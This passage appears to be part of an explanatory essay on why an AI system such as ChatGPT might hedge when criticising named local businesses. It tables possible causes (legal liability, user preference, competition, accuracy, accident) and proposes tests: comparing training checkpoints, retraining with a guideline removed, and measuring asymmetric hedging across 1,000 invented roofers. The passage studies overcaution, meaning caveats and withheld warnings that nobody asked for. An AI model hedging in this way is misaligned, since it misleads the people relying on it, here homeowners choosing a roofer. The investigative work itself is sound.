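| Fear of liability | A training guideline or filter that changed soon after a complaint, with a ticket citing legal risk |
| User preference | Experiments in which users preferred the version with fewer caveats, followed by its release |
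| Competition | Product reviews that compare refusal rates or test scores with a rival's before a change |
| Better accuracy | A rule that removes a warning once errors on that subject fall below a set level |
| Accident | Reward scores that mark down disclaimers, with no instruction to do so |

Saved copies of a model from different stages of training would help show when a change happened. If disclaimers disappeared during preference training, before any safety or legal review, the cause would more likely be accident or preference than a lawyer's decision. A developer could also retrain a small model with one guideline removed to see whether the disclaimers came back.

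GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers report how well a model follows each of their rules, before and after release. Such reports would show when an assistant began to hedge more about named people, but readers would learn the reason only if the developer also explained each change to the rules.

Outsiders can run a cruder test by giving an assistant equally strong evidence for and against 1,000 invented roofers and counting how often it hedges. A developer worried about misleading homeowners would want it to hedge unsupported praise and criticism about equally, since either can lead someone to the wrong roofer, while a developer worried about defamation would care mainly about the criticism. If the assistant hedged 60% of its warnings and 10% of its recommendations, legal caution would be a plausible reason, although politeness in the training text could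 also produce some of the gap.

The state lawsuits may bring some internal records to light, because the states can demand documents from OpenAI as their cases proceed. A memo from a lawyer recommending that ChatGPT stop criticising local businesses would be the clearest evidence of defensive training, but legal advice is usually privileged, so a court would be less likely to order OpenAI to hand over that memo than any other document.
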